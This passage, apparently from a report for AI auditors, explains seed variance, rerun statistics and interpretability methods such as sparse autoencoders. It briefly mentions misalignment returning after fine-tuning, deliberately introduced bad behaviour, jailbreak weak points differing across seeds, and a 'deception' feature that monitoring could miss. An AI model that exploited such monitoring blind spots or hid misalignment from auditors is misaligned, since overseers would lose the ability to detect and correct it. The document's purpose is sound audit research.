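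Critics reply that developers still mostly patch finished models, training them further when they misbehave and then testing them again. Such targeted repairs can be fragile, as in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, where misalignment came back despite a penalty designed to block it. The critics think researchers need to learn to predict behaviour from the training set-up, intervene while it is forming and design training to produce the behaviour they want. They can also point out that the existing theory is weaker than its successes suggest. Kalra and Barkeshli note that the derivation of μP assumes few training steps relative to the width and a fixed amount of data, neither of which holds for most large runs.

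The two positions are closer than they seem, because the optimists' best evidence concerns loss and stability, while the critics worry mainly about behaviour. Both sides can accept a correct prediction made before the run as the standard of success. An auditor can apply this standard by asking for the developer's dated forecasts and comparing them with the finished model. A developer who used transfer or fitting should have a forecast for the settings and probably one for the loss. If there is also a forecast for honesty or harmfulness, the auditor should ask what it was based on.

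## Measuring how much behaviour varies between equally good models

If nobody can predict a behaviour from the configuration, an auditor can have the model retrained and check whether the behaviour changes. If it differs between runs with equally good selection scores, the training is underspecified, and the released model has the behaviour by chance.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name. One of their examples is a model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it, so both rows of the table fit the same data. (The last column follows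 from the model's equations.)

| Transmission rate $\beta$ | Days infectious $D$ | Early growth rate per day | Largest share of people infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.30 | 8% |
| 0.35 | 20 | 0.30 | 58% |

Gradient descent returns one pair or the other depending on the value of $D$ it starts from.

### The retraining procedure

To look for underspecification in a trained network, an auditor can follow three steps:

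1. Train the model again several times with new seeds, and several more times under configurations close to the winning one.
2. Keep the runs whose selection scores are indistinguishable from the winner's.
3. Compare these runs on stress tests, which examine behaviour that the selection score doesn't measure and which the search never used.

A stress test might score the model separately for different groups of people, or on data that differ from the training data in a known way. It might also change one detail of an input, for example from "a man" to "a woman", and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

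D'Amour and colleagues ask whether the resulting variation is large, whether the selection score predicts it, and whether it exceeds what random errors would produce. If the stress-test results closely follow the selection score, the runs were not equally good, and the auditor should keep fewer of them in step 2.

Step 2 needs a tolerance, which the auditor can get by measuring how much the score varies when only the seed changes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the validation losses of five such runs, for language models with 300 million weights, had a standard deviation of about 0.008. The difference in loss between two runs then has a standard deviation of $0.008 \times \sqrt 2$, or about 0.011, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

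Developers often quote a margin of error that accounts only for the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a margin of 3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and roughly twice as much variation between fine-tuning runs. Adding questions would shrink the margin but would not reduce the variation between runs.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, show how much this matters when someone claims that one medical-imaging method beats another. They add the variance between seeds to the usual squared standard error of the difference:

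$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{test}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

If each method's score varies by one point between seeds ($\delta = 0.01$), the standard error can't fall below 1.4 points, however many patients are in the test. A lead of less than about 2.3 points leaves more than a 5% chance that the other method is really better. Sanchez and colleagues took the one-point figure from studies with fewer than 200 test cases each, and they acknowledge it may be too high for larger tests.

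Step 1 includes nearby configurations because changing the seed covers only some of the alternatives. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that changing only the seed yields "a small biased slice" of the models an architecture can produce. If learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.0004 score equally well, the developer could have shipped either model. D'Amour and colleagues trained three types of network, with five seeds each, to predict kidney injury from hospital records.

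Developers have often already trained some of these alternatives during the search. If nine of the 71 discarded runs in the earlier example scored within the tolerance, the auditor needs only their weights, so it is worth asking developers to keep the weights of discarded runs.

### Stable scores, unstable behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues applied this procedure to image classifiers and language models, among others. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in seed. They also pretrained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task.

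| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Accuracy on pixelated photographs 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 100 models that judge whether sentences have similar meanings | Correlation with human judgements 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender stereotypes 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with gender stereotypes 0.26 to 0.51 |

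The classifiers' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

The stereotype test for sentence similarity used sets of sentences such as "a woman is walking", "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". The researchers measured how much higher a model's similarity score was for the doctor and woman sentences than for the doctor and man sentences, and repeated this for many professions. They then correlated these differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model whose scores did not depend on gender would show no correlation.

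Accuracy hardly predicted reliance on gender either, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A developer could therefore have chosen a model with weaker stereotypes while losing little or no accuracy, but would have had to measure the stereotypes to identify that model.

Some stress tests showed much less variation. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was 0.2 points. Results on different stress tests were mostly weakly related, so an auditor who finds stable behaviour on one should not assume it on others.

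### Whether lucky seeds are better

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary data. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points, enough to make some seeds look worth choosing.

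To test this, he split the 10,000 test photographs in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average there.

The networks' errors were almost independent of one another. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult photograph correctly and 60.7% another. If these successes were independent, 22.0% of networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. When errors are independent, the variance in the error rate on a test of $n$ photographs is

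$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that get photograph $i$ wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Real differences between the networks must account for the excess, which gives them a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}$, or 0.034 points. (Jordan's unrounded figure is 0.033.)

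This weakens Bethard's advice to tune the seed like any other hyperparameter. With a network like Jordan's, a developer who picks the best of many seeds gets a better test score but not a better model. The advice may still hold when training is unstable. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. He used the same method to estimate real differences between runs of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

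The size of real differences between runs also depends on the configuration. In Jordan's experiments on CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest accuracy and the least variation. Doubling it raised the standard deviation of the test score only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but made the variance due to real differences about five times as large. He conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that doesn't cause such differences. If so, a search that picks a slightly higher rate by chance may choose a configuration where one run represents the others poorly, and an auditor would want more seeds.

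### How both findings can be true

Jordan's result concerns new data of the same kind as the training data, while D'Amour and colleagues found the large differences on unfamiliar data. Jordan saw the same pattern in 1,000 classifiers he trained on ImageNet. The estimated standard deviation of their real accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

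He doesn't know why this happens, but shortcuts are one plausible reason. Suppose half the runs recognise cows by shape and half by grass, and only five of 10,000 test photographs show a cow off grass. The networks that rely on grass lose at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on this test, too little to notice among the random errors. On a stress test of only cows off grass, they might get nearly every picture wrong, and these errors would no longer average out because they have a common cause.

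D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically. Any two copies with different random features had practically the same error on ordinary data. But for each copy, a particular small shift in the inputs could roughly triple its error while barely affecting the other's. An auditor therefore cannot assume that models with similar error on familiar data will still have similar error when the data changes.

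### Results from language models

Later studies of language models also found that averages were stable but details varied. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new pretraining runs. Together with the existing runs, these gave ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, except for two of the 410-million-weight runs, whose loss had jumped during training.

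The individual answers differed much more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. By the end of training $\kappa$ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so this means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. They can have equal accuracy and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. Some of this is probably the kind of independent error that Jordan describes, since models this small must often guess.

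The amount of disagreement depends on the size of the model and on the words being predicted. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models gave to the next token. Early in training the models became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, while the smallest never converged again. Agreement was more reliable on common words than on rare ones. This is encouraging for larger models on everyday text, but an auditor may be most interested in rare situations.

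A behaviour can appear in every run and still vary in strength. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a phase of training in which small language models do worse than chance on sentences that repeat a name. The phase occurred in all nine PolyPythias runs tested, but accuracy at its lowest point was 14.7% in one and 36.3% in another. Someone who had seen only one of these runs could have predicted that the phase would occur in the others, but not how far accuracy would fall.

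Two studies of "pre-pretraining", a short stage of training on artificial data before ordinary text, show how much the choice of measurement matters. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that results varied unexpectedly widely across three runs of identical set-ups, although one set-up helped consistently. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three pairs of runs, one pair per seed, for a model with 3 billion weights. The effect on each category of practical task had the same direction in all three pairs, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so these runs support a claim about practical tasks but not about grammar.

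### Which groups bear the errors

Models with equal overall scores can make their mistakes on different people. *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (Forde, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier with ten equally common classes and 94% accuracy. It could be right 94% of the time on each class, or always right on nine and right only 40% of the time on the tenth.

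Researchers trained CheXNet, a network that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays, 50 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training images. The usual summary score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For every condition studied, the 50 scores lay within 0.023 of one another.

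For each run, Forde and colleagues also compared how often the model detected a condition in men and in women who had it. For one condition, the gap between the sexes varied by 22.6 percentage points across runs. A developer who picks the run with the highest AUC therefore also determines, without checking, how missed diagnoses are distributed between men and women.

Some of that variation may be noise of the kind Jordan measured, because the study included conditions with little more than 50 affected patients of each sex. Suppose a condition has 100 affected patients of each sex, and every model has an independent 80% chance of detecting it in each patient. The gap in detection rates between the sexes then has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and the highest and lowest gaps among 50 models would typically differ by about 25 points. A model that looks unfair to women in this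 sample might therefore not look unfair in another. An auditor can check by measuring the gap in half of the patients and seeing whether it persists in the other half.

D'Amour and colleagues made a related check on ten classifiers of skin conditions, whose accuracy differed more from one classifier to another on some skin types than overall. They shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small groups would produce by chance. Chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four types tested, but for the other, shuffling produced as much variation only 3% of the time. They call this result exploratory, but it gives an auditor a reason to examine that group more closely.

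Developers can also change who is affected by a model's errors by selecting models on a different score. Forde and colleagues imagine two cancer detectors. One is 94% accurate overall (89% for women and 99% for men), and the other is 91% accurate overall (90% for women and 92% for men). If the disease is breast cancer, which is much more common in women, the second model may miss fewer cases despite its lower overall accuracy.

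### Grid cells and the share of settings that work

Researchers sometimes mistake the effect of particular settings for a general property of neural networks. One example involves grid cells, neurons in animals' brains that fire when the animal crosses any of the points in a regular hexagonal pattern. Networks trained to keep track of their position sometimes develop similar units. Some researchers therefore claimed that learning to navigate is enough to produce grid cells, which could explain why brains have them.

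In 2022 Schaeffer and colleagues tested the claim with large hyperparameter sweeps. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports that most of their networks formed no grid cells. The cells appeared under specific hyperparameters and a training target shaped like the difference between two bell curves. Anyone who saw only the successful configurations would have greatly overestimated how general the result was.

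An earlier paper, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), shows the same problem on a small scale. It reports training an image-based navigation network with high and low learning rates and with strict and loose limits on gradient size. Of the four combinations, only a low rate with a strict limit produced hexagonal grids. Higher learning rates tended to produce four-sided ones.

A sweep can cover many configurations or repeat each one several times, but there usually isn't enough compute to do much of both. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a sweep over ten values each of three settings, with one seed for each of the 1,000 configurations. Each value was therefore used in 100 networks, which gives good evidence about average effects. But if one configuration behaves differently from its neighbours, an auditor would need to repeat it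 with different seeds to tell whether the setting or the seed caused the difference.

Likewise, when a developer claims that a training method "produces honest models", the auditor should ask for what share of the configurations and seeds it did so.

### How many reruns are enough

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all possible reruns would show some harmful behaviour. If reruns are independent, the chance that none of $n$ shows it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the frequency of a behaviour that never appeared:

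$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Reruns, none showing the behaviour | 95% upper bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five reruns without the behaviour are therefore compatible with it appearing in almost half of all runs. The upper bound on its frequency is about $3/n$ once $n$ is large, so an auditor needs twice as many runs to halve the bound.

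Cost usually determines the number of runs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether training a model to agree with itself strengthens or weakens bad behaviour they had deliberately introduced. They used five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion weights but only one for the 70-billion-weight models, "due to compute". Their general conclusions draw on many combinations of model, method and behaviour, so they don't depend on any one run. But if a particular 70-billion-weight model fails to show a behaviour, that result rules out very little, because the upper bound on the share of further runs that would show it is still 95%.

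The reruns must also be independent with respect to the behaviour being measured. D'Amour and colleagues had 100 fine-tuned models for each task. If none had shown a particular behaviour, the formula would give a bound of 3%. But all 100 came from five pretraining runs, so if pretraining determines the behaviour, the effective number of reruns is five and the bound is 45%.

An unreliable test weakens the bound too. If the test detects the behaviour in only half of the models that have it, 59 clean results put an upper bound of 5% on the frequency of detectable cases, so the bound on the real frequency is 10%.

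Even when some reruns show the behaviour, the share that would show it is still highly uncertain. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million weights were outliers, so a standard 95% interval for the share of outliers is about 3% to 56%.

These figures describe what the training procedure tends to produce. The released model still has to be tested, because it may be among the minority that behave badly. The figures matter most when a developer plans to retrain the model or cites the good behaviour of earlier versions as evidence about a new one.

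### Cheaper substitutes

Few auditors can afford to pretrain a large language model even twice. A cheaper option is to keep one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this with three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, and notes that even these comparisons are rare because of their cost.

Repeating only the fine-tuning misses variation that comes from pretraining. In D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun task, how much models relied on gender tended to be similar within a pretraining run but differed between runs.

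Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the size of this omission for safety training. They started with 75 models of about a billion weights, one for each combination of 25 pretraining datasets and three seeds. They gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds, making 150 models. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests, and correlated these rates between models, correcting for random variation in the answers.

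| What differed between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Safety-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed as well | 0.811 |
| Pretraining data as well | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed a model's weak points almost as much as pretraining on different data. An auditor who repeated only the safety training would have wrongly concluded that the weak points hardly depend on chance.

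The variance in the overall failure rate was split differently, with the choice of data accounting for about 49%, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares have wide margins of error, but they suggest that repeated fine-tuning would miss much of the variation in this measure too.

Chang and colleagues also mention earlier work that repeated only the last 1% of pretraining and still found differences in what the models refused after identical safety training. An auditor could do this with a small fraction of the compute needed for a full rerun, but the copies would share whatever the model learned in the first 99%.

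Another substitute is to measure variation in a small model and assume that it applies to the large one. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of how to clean web text for pretraining, used five seeds for each of two datasets at 400 million weights, the smallest size tested. It describes this as common practice. Every score with the better dataset was higher than every score with the other. That is good evidence for the comparison at that size, but larger models could vary less or more. Fehlauer and colleagues' larger models agreed with one another more closely than their smaller ones did, whereas both PolyPythias outliers were at the largest size. If the large model is near the size at which a behaviour first appears, where results split into clusters, the small model may not show the behaviour at all.

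A developer with a small budget can also repeat only the most important run. The study of pre-pretraining on synthetic data used single runs for most of its experiments and added two seeds only for the configuration that its conclusions mainly depended on. This is sensible as long as the developer chooses the configuration for its importance and not because its first result looked good.

Full pretraining reruns are scarce even at moderate sizes. van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-weight models that another team trained from different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public. For a much larger model, an auditor will normally have a single pretraining run. By fine-tuning that model repeatedly, the auditor can support a claim about what further fine-tuning of it would do, but not about what another pretraining run would produce.

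## Inspecting what the chosen model computes

Without retraining a model, an auditor can look inside it for the mechanism that produces its answers. Knowing this mechanism may let the auditor predict what the model will do with untested inputs and tell apart two models with the same selection score.

Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Its explanations are hard to check for large language models because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. They are easier to check on a small problem such as addition, where people already understand some of the possible solutions.

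### Two ways to add on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 is 70, which leaves a remainder of 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so they could check every answer. They used 80% of the sums for training and the rest for validation.

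Each network learns an embedding, a list of coordinates, for every number. In many of the networks the embeddings form circles, like the hours on a clock face. On one such circle, the number $a$ has the coordinates

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

where $k$ is a whole number. If $k$ is 1, each number sits 6.1° further round than the one before.

Nanda and colleagues had already found networks that add numbers by adding their angles, which is how people add hours on a clock. This Clock algorithm has three steps:

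1. Place both numbers on the circle. With $k = 1$, 40 is at 244.1° and 30 is at 183.1°.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at the sum of the two angles, using identities such as $\cos(wa+wb) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$. The sum is 427.1°, or 67.1° after a full turn.
3. Compare this point with the position of every possible answer $c$, which gives each answer the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

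The number 11 sits at 67.1°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. Its neighbours 10 and 12 get 0.994.

Zhong and colleagues discovered a second method, the Pizza algorithm, which works with points inside the circle:

1. Place both numbers on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. For 40 and 30, the average lies at 213.6°, halfway between them, at a distance of 0.86 from the centre.
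3. Double the angle of the average, again giving 427.1°, or 67.1°, and compare the result with every possible answer.

The doubling also removes an ambiguity. The sum 5 + 6 is 11 too, but the average of those points lies at 33.6°, directly opposite 213.6°. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly equal to $\cos 2t$. The score is approximately

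$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre. For 40 + 30, the scores are 0.862 for 11 and 0.857 for 12.

The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The average of the points for 1 and 30 is only 0.027 from the centre, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. Networks avoid such errors by using several circles with different values of $k$. The points for 1 and 30 are almost next to each other when $k$ is 2, and their average is 0.999 from the centre.

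### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues studied two networks in detail. Model B was an ordinary one-layer transformer, whose attention layer can multiply information from the two numbers, as the Clock algorithm requires. In Model A, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so the network had no easy way to multiply. It could still compute absolute values with ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, because $|x| = \max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)$.

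Two measures distinguish the algorithms. The first, gradient symmetry, compares how the score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Gradient symmetry is the average cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, which is 1 (or 100%) when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

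Distance irrelevance uses the scores of correct answers. In the Pizza formula these depend on the difference $a-b$, so pairs with the same difference should have the same score. The measure is

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of scores among pairs with the same difference}}{\text{spread of scores among all pairs}}$$

where the spread is the standard deviation. A perfect Pizza network would have a value of 0.

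| Measure | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The researchers also compared the formulas directly with Model A's scores after removing all but one circle. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variation and the Clock formula 75.4%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted the wrong explanation.

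The explanation of Model B is also incomplete. The Clock formula gives every correct answer the same score, but with a single circle, Model B's scores varied with the sum $a+b$. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step is imprecise.

Some of the structure inside a network may contribute little to its output. An auditor who looked only at Model A's embeddings would have seen six good circles, but the model's accuracy depended almost entirely on three of them. Removing the other three reduced accuracy only to 99.7%, and on their own they gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues think these less important circles helped early in training and lost their role later, partly because of weight decay.

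Interventions can catch this kind of mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends checking whether removing a feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. Model A's three minor circles fail the first two checks.

### How attention and width decide which algorithm appears

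Zhong and colleagues introduced a hyperparameter called the attention rate to find out when each algorithm appears. It blends constant attention weights, as in Model A (rate 0), with ordinary ones, as in Model B (rate 1). They trained many one-layer networks with random attention rates and widths from 32 to 512.

Low attention rates mostly produced Pizza networks, and high rates mostly produced Clock networks. The boundary between them was fairly sharp, and the attention rate at which it occurred rose almost linearly with network width. The researchers attribute this to width making a network's other layers more powerful but helping attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. They also trained networks of width 1,024 with ordinary attention and, after several tries, got a Pizza network.

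Every network they plotted had perfect validation accuracy, because they had removed the runs that fell short. A developer who selected by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either algorithm. The effect of width is also a problem for anyone who tunes a narrow proxy model and transfers the settings to a wider one. Both networks might answer every sum correctly, but the proxy could use the Clock algorithm while the wide network uses the Pizza algorithm. This is only a toy task, but it shows that settings can transfer successfully even if the two networks compute their answers differently.

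Most of the networks fitted neither description. The embeddings counted as circular in only 34% of the one-layer networks, and in 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their standard for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been nearly circular. Even so, most of the networks had no explanation, although they were perfectly accurate on one of the best-understood tasks in the field.

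The result also depended on details that a developer might not think of as settings. In a separate experiment without attention, networks that added the two embeddings behaved very differently from networks that concatenated them. This choice would normally appear only in the code.

### The argument that both are the same algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same procedure in different ways. They base their account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both. Exactly one number fits because 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 share no factors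 other than 1.

Since 59 is prime, the problem has no exact split of this kind. McCracken and colleagues say that networks split it approximately. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the network combines several circles to find the one answer that fits them all.

Model A's three main circles have $k$ equal to 17, 3 and 44. The neighbours of 11 are different on each:

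| Circle | Closest to 11 | Next closest |
|---|---|---|
| $k=17$ | 4 and 18 | 25 and 56 |
| $k=3$ | 31 and 50 | 30 and 51 |
| $k=44$ | 7 and 15 | 3 and 19 |

On one circle, the correct answer, 11, scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.994, so a little noise could change the answer. If a network adds up the Clock scores from all three circles, 11 gets 3, while the best wrong answers, 31 and 50, get 1.94.

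McCracken and colleagues proved that a network needs few circles even when there are many numbers. With $m$ circles chosen at random and $n$ possible answers, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For a probability of 95% and $\delta = 0.1$, this requires six circles for 59 numbers, eight for 590 and nine for 5,900. The proof assumes that every neuron follows a simple wave, but trained networks matched the prediction well, and their number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. Networks that used a single circle were rare and appeared only at the edge of the hyperparameter grid, so a wider search might find more of them.

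The argument has limits, since simple networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings used about $n/2$ circles, many more than the procedure needs. Claims of universality in this field also call for caution. McCracken and colleagues recount that an earlier team extended the Clock algorithm into a general account of how networks learn such tasks, including the combination of permutations. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

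### When two models count as the same

Zhong and colleagues and McCracken and colleagues can both be right, because they describe the networks at different levels.

| Level of description | Are Models A and B the same? | What an auditor could predict from it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the 3,481 sums | Yes | Nothing about a damaged or altered network |
| Abstract procedure | Yes, if McCracken and colleagues are right | Roughly how many circles the network needs |
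| Operations used | No | Which sums go wrong first if circles are lost |
| Individual neurons | No | What happens if someone deletes a particular neuron |

When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Because the models use different operations, compressing both to save memory might cause different errors in each.

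It seems best to use the least detailed description that still predicts the behaviour being audited. An auditor who only wants to know whether the released network adds correctly can treat two different addition algorithms as equivalent, but would have to distinguish them to approve a compressed version of the network. A developer's claim that two runs "learned the same thing" therefore means little unless it specifies the level of description.

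### Whether circuits persist in language models

Researchers studying language models usually take one task at a time and look for its circuit, a small set of components that carries out the task. For example, they found a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with the right name (here, "Anna").

Most circuits have been identified in only one model. In *Position*, which calls for research on how training produces behaviour, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually don't know whether a circuit in GPT-2 Small also exists in the next larger version, under another seed or at an earlier checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues (2024), whom they cite as an exception, followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the general mechanism stayed the same while the components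 carrying it out kept changing. Rivière and Trott (2025) found something similar across seeds. The attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that contributed most to choosing between a word's meanings were in different layers in different runs.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a model at the wrong level. So if a developer retrains a model, an auditor can reasonably guess that the general mechanism from the previous audit still applies, but has to find its components again. Any monitoring program that reads particular neurons would also need those neurons located again.

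The general mechanism may change as well. Biderman and colleagues mention several studies in which it varied widely between runs and the resulting models behaved differently in unusual cases. It can also change during training. Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern that appeared early in the training of a Clock network and later faded. Induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time, appear as language models get better at learning from their prompts, but a model relies on them less once it has memorised a task. An auditor who has inspected a checkpoint should therefore repeat the main checks on the released model.

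A readable component may also be left over from an earlier stage of training. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, and researchers once hoped to explain the classifiers through them. These neurons turned out to harm performance, and later work explained them as remnants of early training, much like Model A's minor circles.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

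Explaining a whole language model is far beyond current methods, but an auditor may only need to know what one stage of training changed. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model the auditor has already examined. The auditor can run the same text through both versions and subtract their activations, the numbers that units inside the network produce:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

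Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so each unit usually has a similar role in both versions. A large or consistent difference therefore points to something the fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues (2025) gave such comparisons to a language-model agent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than methods that only prompted the model.

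Subtraction doesn't work for two runs that started from different random weights, because the order of units in each network is arbitrary and unit 12 in one has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other. An auditor who wants to compare the winner of a search with a discarded run that scored equally well therefore needs a method that first finds what the two networks have in common.

### Sparse autoencoders and their settings

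Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to split the activations into readable features. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

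The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths from being negative. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. In the original version, training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i$$

A larger penalty $\alpha$ forces more strengths to zero. The TopK version instead keeps only the $k$ largest strengths (a different $k$ from the one that defines the circles). Researchers or a language model then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature.

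The person who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose the number of features, the penalty or $k$, the amount of training and the seed. The auditor's tool is therefore also the product of a hyperparameter search, and its settings affect what the auditor sees. Barez and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. In a badly tuned sparse autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may rarely or never activate. As the number of features grows, a feature for the word "bank" may split into one for rivers and one for finance. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, so that a feature for "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short". Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" might miss one common kind of deception, and an auditor who relied on it would get a false negative.

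Some researchers compare models with a related network called a crosscoder, which learns one list of features from the activations of two models and a separate set of directions for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature's direction has length 1.0 for the winner of a search and 0.02 for a discarded run, the winner may have learned something that the discarded run did not. But the difference could also depend on the crosscoder's own settings and seed, so an auditor should check that it appears again in a second crosscoder.

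### How many features survive a change of seed

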